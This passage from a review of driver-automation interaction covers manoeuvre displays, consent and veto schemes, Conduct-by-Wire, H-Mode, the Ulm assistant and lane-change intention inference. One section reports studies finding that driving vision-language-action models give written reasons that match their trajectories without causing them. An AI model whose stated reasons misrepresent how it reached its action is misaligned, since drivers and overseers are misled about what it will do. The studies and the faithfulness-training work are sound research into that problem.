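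Showing other vehicles' trajectories increases the load on the driver, but the driver in the lorry example needs one of them. The planned path is a single line into the left lane, and the driver cannot judge it without knowing where the faster car will be. A display could limit the added load by showing the predicted trajectory of only the vehicle on which the decision depends.

Higher trust is not good evidence that drivers understand more. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) varied the content of a spoken message across three conditions while drivers also worked on another task. Its premise was that distrustful drivers try to both watch the road and do the other task, whereas well-informed drivers can trust the car and concentrate fully on the other task. That would be a bad outcome at Level 2, because a driver who is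 concentrating on something else is less likely to catch a wrong decision, however clearly the car displays it.

### Reasons in sentences

Some recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, are neural networks that take in camera images and generate both a written reason and a trajectory. Behind the lorry, such a model might generate "move left to pass the slower lorry" and then a path into the left lane. The sentence gives the reason for the manoeuvre, which a tick or an arrow does not.

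The sentence a car shows to explain its planned path may mislead the driver. If the path doesn't match the sentence, the driver will soon notice. It is harder to notice when the path matches the sentence but doesn't depend on it. Suppose the car shows that it plans to move left because of a lorry, and the driver sees that the lorry is about to leave at the exit. If the lorry really is the reason, the car should drop its plan once the lorry has gone. If the sentence had no influence on the path, the driver can't count on the car to do so.

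*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes how a gap can arise between a driving model's explanation and its action. Some models derive the text and the trajectory from the same visual features without making the trajectory depend on the text, so the text may justify the action after the fact. Training can also favour the direct route from images to trajectory, so that a model learns to ignore its own text. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at its action, from functional reasoning, which improves the driving whether or not it is faithful.

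To test whether a stated reason caused an action, researchers change the reason, hold everything else fixed and compare the trajectories. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They reversed decisions, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", inserted decisions from other scenes, deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. Any change of wording can affect a model slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured how much the trajectory changed when they blanked the cameras.

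Two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more to the presence of text than to its meaning. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved their trajectories by an average of 15.65% of the camera effect, while changing its meaning moved them by 3.26%. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 did react to meaning. The three kinds of changed decision moved its trajectory by 14 to 19% of the camera effect. Its predecessor, Alpamayo-R1, reacted strongly to only one of the three.

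Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's path went in the direction given in its unedited sentence. On one set of scenes, AutoVLA's path matched its sentence in 187 of 202 cases. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in 71 of 155, about as often as chance would produce, even though it depended more on the text. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, which may shape both its sentence and its path, and this could explain its better result. Small manoeuvres may partly explain Alpamayo's poor result, because the test used the side on which the trajectory ended, and on a bend a car that moves slightly left can still end further right.

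Using a simulator, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, also found that a model's stated intention can agree with its action without causing it. ORION's stated intention to accelerate, hold speed or slow down agreed with its action in 74 to 100% of cases, depending on the situation and distance. But when they inserted a text that made ORION plan a shorter path, the same text with all its words shuffled had practically the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled it. The text therefore influenced the trajectory through something other than its meaning.

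The meaning of the inserted text affected how far Alpamayo-1.5 planned to drive. On an empty road, an inserted sentence about a car ahead shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by 39 centimetres. When the researchers kept inserting such text as the car drove, it was 20 metres behind where it would normally have been after 5.9 seconds. Text calling for acceleration lengthened the planned distance by 8 centimetres.

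Nguyen and colleagues and Manalu and colleagues both found that the meaning of the text affects Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory, but they describe the strength of the effect differently because they compared it with different things. Manalu and colleagues call it weak relative to the much larger effect of blanking the cameras. Nguyen and colleagues call it strongly causal, having compared it with ordinary variation on an empty road, where no visible obstacle competed with the text. They also caution that the simulator looks unlike Alpamayo's training data, which probably weakened the model's vision and made the text more influential than it would be on a real road.

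In a further test, Manalu and colleagues changed the scene instead of the sentence, erasing from the camera images the object that a model had named as its reason. The models stopped mentioning the object, which is reassuring, but the new trajectory did not always carry out the newly stated manoeuvre. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if the scene changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Across the models, accuracy on these questions had no statistical correlation with trajectory accuracy. A convincing answer about a lorry would therefore not be good evidence that the car will handle it well.

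### Making the stated reason true

Developers can train models to give more faithful reasons. Foutter and colleagues first used 200 samples to compare Alpamayo with and without additional training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. This training often improved the trajectory even when an annotator judged the reasoning unchanged or worse. The researchers then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to score whether each step of the text fits the scene and the earlier steps, and used its scores as a reward. This improved faithfulness by 4% over an existing method that rewards agreement between text and action, and by 18% over one that rewards only accurate trajectories.

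These are gains in consistency, and Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can produce consistent text while computing its action by another route. The same limit applies to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which proposes checking whether the text and trajectory agree while the car is driving. This check could stop a car from displaying "moving left" while it prepares to stay in its lane, but it could not detect a separate route in a model like ORION, whose sentences mostly agree with what it does.

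*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes its reasons from a rule-based planner instead. As the planner computes a trajectory, it records its constraints, candidate manoeuvres, safety checks and scores, and software turns this record into text for training a neural network. Similarly, in Vanholme's planner, the check that ruled out a lane also supplied the reason sent to the display. A neural network trained on text from a planner's records learns from true explanations of another planner's decisions, but it could still learn to produce the trajectory without using the text. Researchers would therefore have to test this network, too, by editing its sentences and seeing whether the trajectory changes.

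## How a driver accepts, chooses or changes a manoeuvre

Once the car has shown its plan, the driver can respond by touching a screen, speaking, making a gesture or moving a control. The driver can also do nothing, which may mean that they agree, are still thinking or have not noticed the plan. Designers have to decide in advance how the car should treat a lack of response.

### Consent and veto

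A system that requires consent starts a new manoeuvre only after the driver agrees to it, while one that gives the driver a veto starts the manoeuvre unless the driver objects.

Suppose the car behind the lorry announces that it will let the faster car pass and pull out behind it in twelve seconds, and the driver does not respond. If the car needs the driver's consent, it slows to 90 km/h and follows the lorry. If the driver only has a veto, it pulls out as planned. If the plan was sound, the driver loses some time under consent, since ten kilometres take 73 seconds longer at 90 km/h than at 110. But if the sensors have missed a motorcycle close behind the faster car, pulling out under veto puts the driver in danger, while under consent the driver stays safely behind the lorry.

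This favours consent for overtaking, but only because the car can safely follow the lorry until the driver responds. Where a motorway forks, the car has to take one branch whether or not the driver has chosen. If a child runs into the road, the car can't wait for permission to brake. Designers can therefore require consent for some manoeuvres and not others in the same car. The HAVEit demonstrator needed the driver's acknowledgement to change lanes but not to stay in its lane, and some cars on sale also prompt drivers to confirm a lane change.

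Traffic can change in the two seconds a driver might take to approve a lane change, so the car must check the gap again before it moves. A driver who approves dozens of lane changes a day may stop looking before pressing the button. An extra confirmation step might help, but drivers may not welcome it. In a test of approving manoeuvres on a touch screen, the 18 participants preferred a single tap, although they recognised that systems with safety mechanisms suit complex and fast-changing situations better.

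### Conduct-by-Wire

In Conduct-by-Wire, a concept from the technical university in Darmstadt, the driver selects manoeuvres and the car executes them. In the dissertation *Entwicklung und Evaluation eines Interaktionskonzepts zur manöverbasierten Führung von Fahrzeugen*, Franz (2014) describes the concept and tests several ways of entering manoeuvre commands.

To find out which commands drivers need, researchers showed people films of traffic from the driver's seat and asked them to name each decision the driver made. This produced five commands: go straight on, change lanes left, change lanes right, turn left and turn right. People expected the car to follow the road, brake and move off again without a command, so the car follows the road by default and the driver has to ask for anything else. The driver can switch the system off at any time by braking or turning the wheel.

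If the car is behind a lorry and the driver gives no command, it stays there. If the driver asks for the left lane and there is no room, the car keeps checking for ten seconds, pulls out if a gap appears and otherwise drops the request. The ten-second limit is based on an assumption about how long drivers remain aware of a command they have given.

In the lorry example, this limit means that a request made immediately can expire just as the lane is becoming free. Suppose the automated car calculates that it can't pull out ahead of the faster car. If the automated car then holds its speed, the faster car draws level after nine seconds and is only about 6 metres ahead when the request expires, so the driver has to ask again. A driver who waited three seconds before asking would have a better chance, because the faster car would be 22 metres ahead when that request expired.

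The driver also has to know that a request is pending. In Franz's first simulator study, the car did not show this, and drivers misunderstood which manoeuvre was active. A later version drew a red line over the lane marking while the car waited, and the line began to blink after seven seconds.

Franz also summarises an earlier simulator study by Schreiber, in which 41 people drove 120 kilometres of motorway, once with manoeuvre commands and once with the wheel and pedals. They made 2,636 lane changes by command, 14% fewer than the 3,068 they made by hand. Their usability ratings for the two ways of driving did not differ significantly. Some drivers may have been more content to stay in their lane when the car was steering, or may have found a lane change less worthwhile when it took a command.

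The last of Franz's own studies gives the clearest evidence of how a default can affect drivers. Twenty people, with an average age of 23, drove through towns, along country roads and on a motorway on four days, each a week apart. At certain junctions, the car's default was usually to take a different direction from the signed route to their destination, and at a few it was to stop, so drivers had to enter a command to follow the signs. Franz counted an error at each of these junctions where a driver entered nothing.

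The three command drives in the comparison contained 32 of these junctions per person. Altogether, participants made 55 errors with commands and 5 on the equivalent drives with the wheel and pedals. In 47 of the 55 errors, they had entered no command. Errors fell from an average of 2 per person on the first command drive to 0.2 on the last. Practice with the system probably explains much of this, but the short drives always used the same route, so participants may also have learned the junctions.

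### H-Mode

The H in H-Mode stands for horse. *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, by Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues, describes a version with three modes named after ways of riding. A rider with tight reins directs the horse closely. With loose reins, the rider gives the horse more freedom but can still intervene quickly. A rider who puts the reins down lets the horse choose the way.

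| Mode | Who selects the manoeuvre | If the driver does nothing behind the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Tight Rein | The driver, who steers and controls the speed with some help | The car warns the driver, and takes over if the situation becomes critical |
| Loose Rein | The driver, with a short movement of the control | The car follows the lorry |
| Secured Rein | The automation | The car may overtake by itself |

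Sensors in the prototype's side-stick measured how firmly the driver held it. Gripping the stick firmly selected Tight Rein and holding it lightly selected Loose Rein. Letting go selected Secured Rein if the road was suitable for that mode. The driver could also change modes with a button.

In Loose Rein, the driver chooses a manoeuvre by briefly steering, accelerating or braking, for example by pushing the stick to the left for the left lane. The automation can misinterpret this input, so a head-up display draws the selected path over the driver's view of the road to let the driver correct mistakes. The driver can choose a manoeuvre at any moment, with no question to answer and no deadline.

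In H-Mode, the effect of the driver doing nothing depends on the mode. In Loose Rein, the car overtakes only if the driver tells it to. In Secured Rein, it can overtake unless the driver takes hold of the stick again. A driver who lets go of the stick to open a bottle of water may switch the car from Loose Rein to Secured Rein. Arrows on a screen and a vibration in the stick signal the change while it is happening, but the driver can't feel the vibration after letting go.

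Baltzer and colleagues tested the prototype in a simulator with 20 people aged 19 to 34, on a three-lane motorway. Participants were most comfortable with the division of control in Loose Rein, rating it 6.1 out of 7 on average. With Loose Rein, they felt safer than in Tight Rein and enjoyed being more involved than in Secured Rein.

Participants rated their awareness of the current mode at 5.35 out of 7 on average, but the standard deviation of 1.93 means some gave much lower ratings. This is a concern because the mode determines whether a driver who does not respond ends up in the left lane. The evaluation relied on ratings and comments, so it does not show how often the automation misread a push of the stick.

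### The Ulm assistant

*Towards Cooperative Driving* (Walch, Sieber and colleagues, 2016) describes an assistant, designed at Ulm University, for a car that drives itself while the driver does something else. When the car reaches the limits of what it can handle, the assistant asks the driver a question instead of handing back the driving, which is the usual remedy. In the paper's example, a broken-down car is blocking the lane. The automation detects only a stationary object, but a person can see at once whether it is a breakdown, an accident or a badly parked car.

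In a simulator study, 32 people travelled along a rural road at 80 km/h and watched film trailers on a tablet next to the steering wheel. Two hundred metres before a broken-down car, a warning replaced the film for four seconds and their own car began slowing to 40 km/h. This gave them about 18 seconds in total. The tablet then showed either two or three options, and a voice read out the question. With two options, participants could have the car turn right before the obstacle or take over the driving. With three, they could also have the car pass on the left.

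Participants answered by touch in half of the trials and by speech in the other half. If they did not answer, the car stopped behind the obstacle. In the full concept, the car would first ask the driver to take over and would stop only if the driver still did not react.

Participants accepted one of the car's proposals in 238 of the 256 trials in which the proposals were permissible, or 93%. In the other 128 trials a road sign ruled the proposals out, but participants still accepted one in 19 of them, or 15%. Ten people made these mistakes, and three of them said afterwards that they had misunderstood the sign. Asking the driver thus filtered out most of the bad proposals, but it offers little protection when the driver makes the same mistake as the car.

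The answers were also slow. With touch, the median answer came 10.4 seconds after the options appeared. Together with the four seconds of warning, that takes about 14 of the 18 seconds. If the car behind the lorry held its speed for that long, it would be 20 metres from the lorry and the faster car would already be 30 metres ahead, so it would be too late to pull out in front of the faster car.

The Ulm assistant could gain time by slowing to 40 km/h, which would be dangerous on a motorway. Behind the lorry, the car can gain time by slowing to 90 km/h, but the driver can then choose only whether to overtake later, so this kind of question suits decisions that can wait.

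Walch and colleagues describe their results as a starting point for further research. Most participants were students, half of them had a background in computer science, and every trial used a similar scene. A driver who meets a blocked lane once a month might take longer to answer than someone who has just practised a dozen times.

### Changing part of a manoeuvre

A driver may agree with the manoeuvre but want the car to carry it out differently. In Conduct-by-Wire, the driver can set the desired speed, a gap of 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds to the vehicle ahead, and one of five positions in the lane. In H-Mode's Loose Rein, the driver adjusts all three with the stick. A push to the left could mean either "drive further left" or "change lanes", which is another reason for displaying the path.

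Even a simple setting can be ambiguous. In the first gesture version of Conduct-by-Wire, drivers slid two fingers forwards to lengthen the gap to the vehicle ahead. Franz reversed this so that the fingers represented the car, and sliding them forwards moved it closer to that vehicle.

The size of the gap can also affect which manoeuvre the car makes. At the lorry's speed, a gap of 2.5 seconds is about 62 metres and a gap of 1 second is 25 metres. With the longer gap, the automated car has to slow down after about seven seconds, while the faster car is still behind it. With the shorter gap, it can hold 110 km/h for more than thirteen seconds, ignoring the few metres it needs to slow down. By then the faster car is 25 metres ahead, and the automated car may be able to pull out without having slowed. A driver who selects a long gap for comfort may therefore spend more time behind lorries without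 knowing that the gap is the reason.

None of these settings controls how strongly the car accelerates. Terken and Pfleging want drivers to be able to request stronger acceleration when pulling out from behind lorries, and to tell the car to start a lane change it is delaying. The instruction to start is more than a change of driving style, because the driver is disputing the system's assessment that the gap is too small.

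Drivers can also correct the car's prediction of what another road user will do. The Honda Research Institute has worked on this under the name "prediction-level intervention". For example, the car may plan to overtake a lorry because it predicts that the lorry will stay on the motorway, but the driver sees that the lorry is about to take the exit. If the driver only rejects the lane change, the prediction stays the same and the car might propose overtaking again a moment later. Correcting the prediction instead allows the planner to reassess every manoeuvre.

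With the first set of invented weights, overtaking scored 0.73 and following scored 0.65. If the lorry is about to leave, following it no longer causes much delay, so the speed rating for following might rise from 0.4 to 0.8. Following would then score 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.85, and the car would stay in its lane.

However, a wrong correction spreads just as widely. A driver who wrongly tells the car that the faster car will slow down could cause the planner to classify a dangerous lane change as safe. Designers could limit the risk by letting drivers add a hazard freely but not remove one that the sensors still detect. The lorry at the exit would be a borderline case, since the driver is telling the car that an obstacle will soon be gone. The car could accept that correction because it would make the car wait.

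### Touch, gesture, speech and gaze

Franz compared three input methods in a simulator study with 50 people on an 18-kilometre stretch of motorway. The first was a touch screen in the middle of the steering wheel. The second was a touch-sensitive pad in the armrest, on which drivers traced the shape of the manoeuvre, such as an S-shaped curve for a lane change. The third, called pieDrive, used the same pad with a semicircular menu in the head-up display. Drivers put a finger anywhere on the pad, slid it towards the segment they wanted and lifted it.

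| Input method | Commands the system missed | Share of time looking at the device | Longest look at the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch screen | 0% | 10.5% | 26 seconds |
| Traced gesture | 25.4% | 0.8% | 8 seconds |
| pieDrive | 21.9% | 0.5% | 3 seconds |

The touch screen registered every command, but drivers had to look at it. All of them repeatedly looked at it for longer than 1.5 seconds, the limit Franz had set. A car travelling at 110 km/h covers 46 metres in that time. Gestures and pieDrive let drivers keep their eyes on the road and the head-up display, but more than a fifth of their commands had no effect. The gaze figures come from 22 of the 50 participants, because not all the recordings were usable.

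Misreading a driver's command can be more dangerous than missing it. In an earlier comparison with 29 people, the system once interpreted a gesture for the right lane as one for the left. Conduct-by-Wire would still have checked for traffic before moving, but the driver would have had to notice the mistake and stop the lane change.

Poor recognition was partly due to the equipment. After improvements to the hardware and software, pieDrive recognised every command in the later study with 20 people. They took an average of 0.87 seconds from touching the pad to lifting their finger. The ten seconds in Ulm are not comparable, because they were measured from when the options appeared and include the time drivers took to look up, understand the scene and decide. Entering the answer takes up little of that time, so a faster input device would not shorten it much.

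Franz ruled out speech because drivers want to talk to their passengers and because background noise makes recognition difficult. In the Ulm study, speech took a median of 11.9 seconds and touch took 10.4, but 17 of the 32 participants preferred speech and 12 preferred touch. Those who preferred speech said it let them keep their eyes on the road and their hands free or on the wheel. Some who preferred touch did not trust the car to understand them, although it had understood every answer.

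An experimenter listened to the spoken answers and entered them, so the times for speech include the experimenter's reaction time but none of the repetitions that a real speech recogniser might need. People took longer to choose from three options (a median of 11.1 seconds) than from two (10.3 seconds). Walch and colleagues suggest leaving "take over" off the list, since a driver can just take the wheel.

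Neither Franz nor Walch and colleagues tested gaze as a way of giving commands. A driver could use it to point out a particular vehicle quickly, for instance to correct the car's prediction about the lorry. But drivers also look at the lorry to see how close it is, and check the mirror without wanting to change lanes. A car that treated every look as a command would often act when the driver hadn't asked it to, so the driver would need to confirm the choice another way, such as by pressing a button on the wheel.

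## How the car infers which manoeuvre the driver wants

A car can also infer from the driver's actions that they want to overtake. When drivers want to pass a lorry, they turn the wheel slightly to the left, press the accelerator and usually signal. They do not have to give a command or use a screen or menu, but the car may infer the wrong manoeuvre.

In *The Biasing of Action Selection Produces Emergent Human-Robot Interactions in Autonomous Driving*, Da Lio, Donà and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways a car can infer what the driver intends. In the first, the car learns which patterns of behaviour usually come before each manoeuvre. In the second, it works out which manoeuvres are possible at that moment and how a driver would carry out each one, then checks which best matches what the driver is doing. They favour the second because the same action can mean different things in different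 places. A driver who signals right may want to stop on the emergency lane of a motorway, turn at a junction or find a parking space along a street.

### A plan for each manoeuvre

In *Follow My Lead*, Weiss and Gerdes (2023) describe a Stanford University system that works in the second way. They modelled it on partner dancing, in which the leader picks the next move from a small set that both dancers know and the follower recognises it from slight cues. In the car, the driver leads and the automation follows. For overtaking, the set contains three manoeuvres: keeping the lane, following the vehicle ahead and passing it.

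HAVEit's co-pilot ranked manoeuvres by its own weights before it computed any trajectories. The Stanford planner computes a trajectory for every available manoeuvre in parallel, and the driver's actions decide between them. Each plan contains the steering angles and the accelerator or brake commands that the manoeuvre would need over the next few moments. The system gives each plan a cost and selects the plan with the lowest:

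inference cost = steering mismatch + pedal mismatch + hysteresis penalty − turn-signal credit

Both mismatches have the same form. For each step of the plan, the system takes the difference d between the planned command and the driver's, and adds

W × log(cosh d) × e^(−γt)

where W is a weight, t is how far ahead the step lies and γ sets how fast the term decays. The function log(cosh d) is close to d²/2 when the difference is small and grows almost in proportion to d when it is large. A difference of 0.1 therefore costs only 0.005, while a difference of 1 costs 0.43 and a difference of 10 costs 9.3. Small wobbles of the wheel hardly count, and one very large difference does not swamp everything else.

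The weight given to a mismatch decays the further ahead it is, because the driver's hands and feet reveal little about what the driver will do several seconds later. An overtaking plan steers left and then right, for example, but the steering wheel has only one position now. Weiss and Gerdes chose γ so that roughly the first half second counts most. If γ were 4 per second, a mismatch half a second ahead would have 14% of the weight of an immediate one, and a mismatch one second ahead would have 2%. This weighting makes it difficult for the system to tell apart two intentions that begin with the same actions.

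Pedal input does not always show which manoeuvre the driver wants. The planner already includes the pedal mismatch when it computes each trajectory, so every plan follows the driver's pedals as far as the manoeuvre allows. If the lorry is still 200 metres away, a plan to follow it and a plan to pass it can both include some acceleration. When the car is close behind the lorry, the plan to follow can't include acceleration, so pressing the accelerator counts in favour of passing.

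### The hysteresis penalty and the turn signal

The hysteresis penalty biases the system towards the current manoeuvre, so that small movements of the wheel don't make it switch back and forth. But this also means the driver may have to exaggerate, steering hard to the left and accelerating strongly, before the system recognises that they want to pass.

The turn signal reduces the need to exaggerate. While it is on, the system subtracts a credit from the cost of the manoeuvre in that direction. The credit grows steadily from zero to a maximum:

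credit = maximum credit × (time since the signal came on ÷ ramp time)

The credit for signalling rises to its maximum over the ramp time and then stays there, so a driver who knocks the stalk by accident and cancels the signal at once gets almost none.

The following numbers are invented. The car is following the lorry. The mismatches add up to 4 for following and 5 for overtaking, and the hysteresis penalty adds another 2 to overtaking. The driver signals left without moving the wheel or pedals, and the credit rises to a maximum of 4.

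| Signal | Cost of following | Cost of overtaking | Inferred manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 4 | 5 + 2 = 7 | Following |
| Halfway through the ramp | 4 | 7 − 2 = 5 | Following |
| Three quarters through the ramp | 4 | 7 − 3 = 4 | Tie |
| End of the ramp | 4 | 7 − 4 = 3 | Overtaking |

The inference changes once the credit exceeds 3, just after three quarters of the ramp. If the ramp lasts two seconds, the change comes after one and a half seconds, during which the car gets 8 metres closer to the lorry.

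After the change, the penalty of 2 applies to following instead. If the driver cancels the signal and the mismatches stay the same, overtaking has the lower score, 5 against 6 for following, so the system still infers overtaking. Before the driver signalled, the system inferred following from the same wheel and pedal positions.

The size of the maximum credit determines whether the signal is a hint or a command. In the example it is a command, because it changes the inference by itself. Weiss and Gerdes wanted drivers to communicate mainly through steering, accelerating and braking. A maximum credit of 2.5 would fit that aim better. The cost of overtaking would then be 4.5 with the signal on, and the driver would still have to turn the wheel a little for the car to infer overtaking.

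### What the car does with its inference

After selecting a plan, the system helps the driver to carry it out. A motor turns the steering wheel towards the planned angle with a torque of

K × (planned angle − driver's angle)

The system takes the planned angle from slightly further along the plan, so the driver feels a correction a little early. The stiffness K rises from a minimum to a maximum as the inferred manoeuvre brings the car closer to a collision or the edge of the road. The minimum is above zero, so the driver always feels some guidance.

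Suppose the stiffness is 0.1 newton metres per degree and the driver turns the wheel 10 degrees to the left to pull out. If the system infers that the driver wants to follow, its plan keeps the wheel straight, and the motor pushes back to the right with 1 newton metre. If it infers that the driver wants to overtake, and its plan calls for 15 degrees to the left, the motor responds to the same 10-degree turn by pulling left with 0.5 newton metres.

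The pedals have no such forces. The car applies the selected plan's accelerator or brake command, which usually stays close to the driver's own. It can brake more than the driver when the car gets too near the vehicle ahead, or accelerate more when the driver passes too slowly.

A head-up display draws the selected plan over the road as a row of spheres at the positions the car will reach. Their colours range from red, where the driver may need to slow down, through yellow to green, where the driver may need to speed up. This gives the driver some of the information that the pedals cannot. The display also shows which manoeuvre the system has inferred, but not whether another was nearly chosen instead.

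### On the test track

Weiss and Gerdes tried the system at Thunderhill Raceway Park in California. The driver sat in a real car but saw virtual traffic through a headset. *Combining Virtual Reality and Steer-by-Wire Systems to Validate Driver Assistance Concepts* (Weiss, Talbot and Gerdes, 2022) describes the car, called X1. Its steering wheel is connected to the road wheels electronically rather than mechanically, so engineers can blend the driver's steering with the automation's and program the forces on the steering wheel.

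In the first test, the driver came up behind a virtual vehicle doing 14 miles per hour (23 km/h) on a two-way road. Another vehicle approached in the opposite lane at 18 miles per hour (29 km/h). The system began to follow the slower vehicle 34 seconds into the recording and limited the driver's acceleration to keep a safe distance. The driver kept accelerating and turned the wheel to the left a couple of times, but the wheel resisted. The system did not recognise that the driver wanted to pass until 41 seconds into the recording. The driver then slowed down and dropped back behind the slower vehicle.

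At about 46 seconds the driver tried again, signalling first, and smaller movements of the wheel and accelerator were enough. As the oncoming vehicle approached, the system steered strongly to the right to avoid it, then to the left so that the car did not turn too far back into its own lane. The system also slowed the car to keep clear of it and accelerated slightly to finish the pass.

The second test had two lanes in the same direction, like the motorway in the lorry example. The driver first moved left without signalling and had to steer a long way against increasing resistance. Later lane changes with the signal on took only slight steering. The system also helped when the manoeuvre was clear. It steered the car back when it nearly left the road, and when the driver returned to the right lane too close to the other vehicle, it slowed the car and pushed the wheel to the left as hard as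 the motor could.

Weiss and Gerdes do not identify the driver or report a group of participants. The driver had also just practised before the second attempt to pass, which weakens the comparison between the two attempts. The inference costs recorded during the test do support their explanation, since the cost of passing fell while the signal was on. But one driver's recording can't show how often the system infers the wrong manoeuvre, or how someone who had never heard of the signal credit would react to a stiff wheel.

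More people have since driven the system. Weiss's *Building up Shared Control and Teleoperation Capabilities in Vehicles* describes moving it to a test car at the technical university in Braunschweig, where 17 laboratory members and collaborators from Volkswagen tried it. He calls their feedback invaluable but reports no measurements. The work raised the question of how to design steering forces that different drivers find comfortable.

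The virtual traffic made a dangerous manoeuvre safe to test, but it also meant that the car did not have to detect other vehicles. Weiss and colleagues write that engineers would have to make several additions before such a system could go on the road, including realistic sensor errors, full motorway speed and real vehicles with human drivers. They had already simulated motorway overtaking in X1 by tripling its speed in the virtual world, so that 20 miles per hour on the track looked like 60. They leave open how to tell when a test platform is realistic enough.

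### Biasing a competition between actions

The automation designed by Da Lio and colleagues, which they call a co-driver, also starts with the possible manoeuvres, but it never explicitly infers what the driver wants. It gives every possible action a value and carries out the highest-valued one. The driver changes these values by steering and using the pedals. Turning the wheel fully to the left doubles the weight of the left lane and cuts the weight of a lane on the right to a tenth. Pressing the accelerator raises the value of faster actions.

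In an invented example, staying behind the lorry has a value of 1 and moving to the left lane a value of 0.7. If the driver turns the wheel halfway to the left, the car gives the left lane a weight of 1.5, which raises its value to 1.05, so the car pulls out. If a vehicle is blocking the left lane, the value of moving there is 0. Multiplying 0 by any weight still gives 0, so the car stays behind the lorry however far the driver turns the wheel.

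They demonstrated this in a driving simulator with five examples on a two-lane road. In the first, the car was following another at 45 km/h where the limit was 50. The co-driver preferred to follow because the small gain in speed did not justify changing lanes. When the driver steered left, the car changed lanes after about 40 metres, or three seconds, and later returned to the right lane by itself. Pressing the accelerator in the same situation also made the car overtake.

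In the third and fourth examples, a second car was travelling at 45 km/h in the left lane. Steering left still produced a lane change, although the driver gained nothing from it. Pressing the accelerator to the floor had no effect, because no faster action was available in either lane. In the last example, an overtaking car was blocking the left lane, and the co-driver did not respond to a full turn of the wheel. It would have changed lanes once the gap opened if the driver had kept requesting it.

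In this design, the driver can make requests but cannot override the car. Da Lio and colleagues justify the car's veto by assuming that the co-driver judges safety correctly, but they acknowledge that this assumption can fail. If something is blocking the road, the car might wait forever, while a person can see that the gravel beside the asphalt is firm enough to drive on. They suggest letting the driver take tighter control when the driver's input exceeds a threshold, but have not tested this. They also suggest that a car unsure of its lane changes could make one only if the driver steers that way, treating the steering as consent.

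The trials used keyboard arrows instead of a wheel and pedals, and the paper explicitly excludes how people would feel or react. It shows that the mechanism works as designed. In this concept, the wheel neither steers the car directly nor pushes back, so when steering has no effect, the driver can't tell from the wheel whether the car misread the request, rejected it as dangerous or judged it to have no benefit.

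### Learning to predict lane changes

Other researchers use the first method, training software on recorded driving. In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) predict whether a vehicle will keep its lane, move left or move right within the next few seconds. They base the prediction on the vehicle's forward and sideways speed and acceleration, and on the distances and relative speeds of up to six neighbouring vehicles. Their data cover about 45,000 kilometres of motorway driving, filmed by drones.

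Their predictor uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate 25 times a second. It starts from the previous estimate, allows for the chance that the driver's intention has changed, and then weighs the new observation. Suppose the estimate for a move to the left is 0.1, and each new observation is three times as likely if the driver is about to move left as if not. Ignoring the chance of a change, the estimate rises to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 over four observations. A single odd observation does not reverse it. This method produced about a third fewer reversals than software that simply took in several video frames at once, with similar accuracy. The Stanford system's hysteresis penalty is also meant to reduce reversals.

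The best version had these accuracies:

| Lane change within the next | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 95.2% | 91.8% | 89.2% |

The last figure covers any lane change within six seconds, so the warning may be only one second, when the vehicle is already drifting. In a five-second lane change that follows HAVEit's polynomial, the middle of the car crosses the line after 2.5 seconds, so a prediction made two seconds before the crossing comes after the car has begun to move sideways. *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* (2025) warns that a network trained to recognise lane changes at one fixed time before they happen may miss them at earlier or later times.

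The test set contained as many lane changes as cases of lane keeping, but on the road lane changes are rare. The Tesla drivers in the study of everyday lane changes made about 7.5 an hour, so a random four-second period has a 0.8% chance of containing one. In the main tests at four seconds, the predictor caught about 93% of lane changes and wrongly predicted a lane change in 1.7% of lane-keeping cases. With those error rates in everyday driving, only about three in ten predicted lane changes would happen. If drivers behind a slow lorry pulled out 30% of the time and the error rates stayed the same, 96% of predicted lane changes would happen.

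Accuracy also depends on where the training data came from. *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* (De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues, 2025) used motorway data from Germany and Hong Kong. Accuracy was 85.44% when the training and test data came from the same place and fell to 71.94% when they came from different places. Training on data from both places raised it to 86.84%.

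These predictors are meant for the vehicles around an automated car, and they are harder to use on the car's own driver when the automation is steering. The vehicle's own motion contributed most to the predictions of Kılınç and colleagues, but here that motion would reflect the automation's control rather than what the driver wants. The car would have to rely on the driver's hands, feet and eyes instead.

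In *Mind2Drive*, Alosaimi, Alhamdan and colleagues (2026) recorded drivers' brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. Four people each drove a nine-kilometre route through Durham, in England, eight times. The best of twelve networks predicted whether they would go straight on, turn left or turn right with 90.7% accuracy, and predictions up to one second ahead were almost as accurate. The networks were trained on one part of each drive and tested on another part of the same drive, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would work for a new driver. Removing interference from the recordings made predictions worse, so some of the useful information may have come from eye and muscle movements, which a car could observe without electrodes.

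A vision-language model can combine such cues with the scene. In an example from *SAFe-Copilot* (2025), the driver brakes hard and glances left, and the model infers that the driver most likely wants to stop for an approaching emergency vehicle or crossing traffic. This approach could capture intentions that a set of three manoeuvres leaves out, but a single plausible example does not show how often the model is right.

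### What a wrong inference costs

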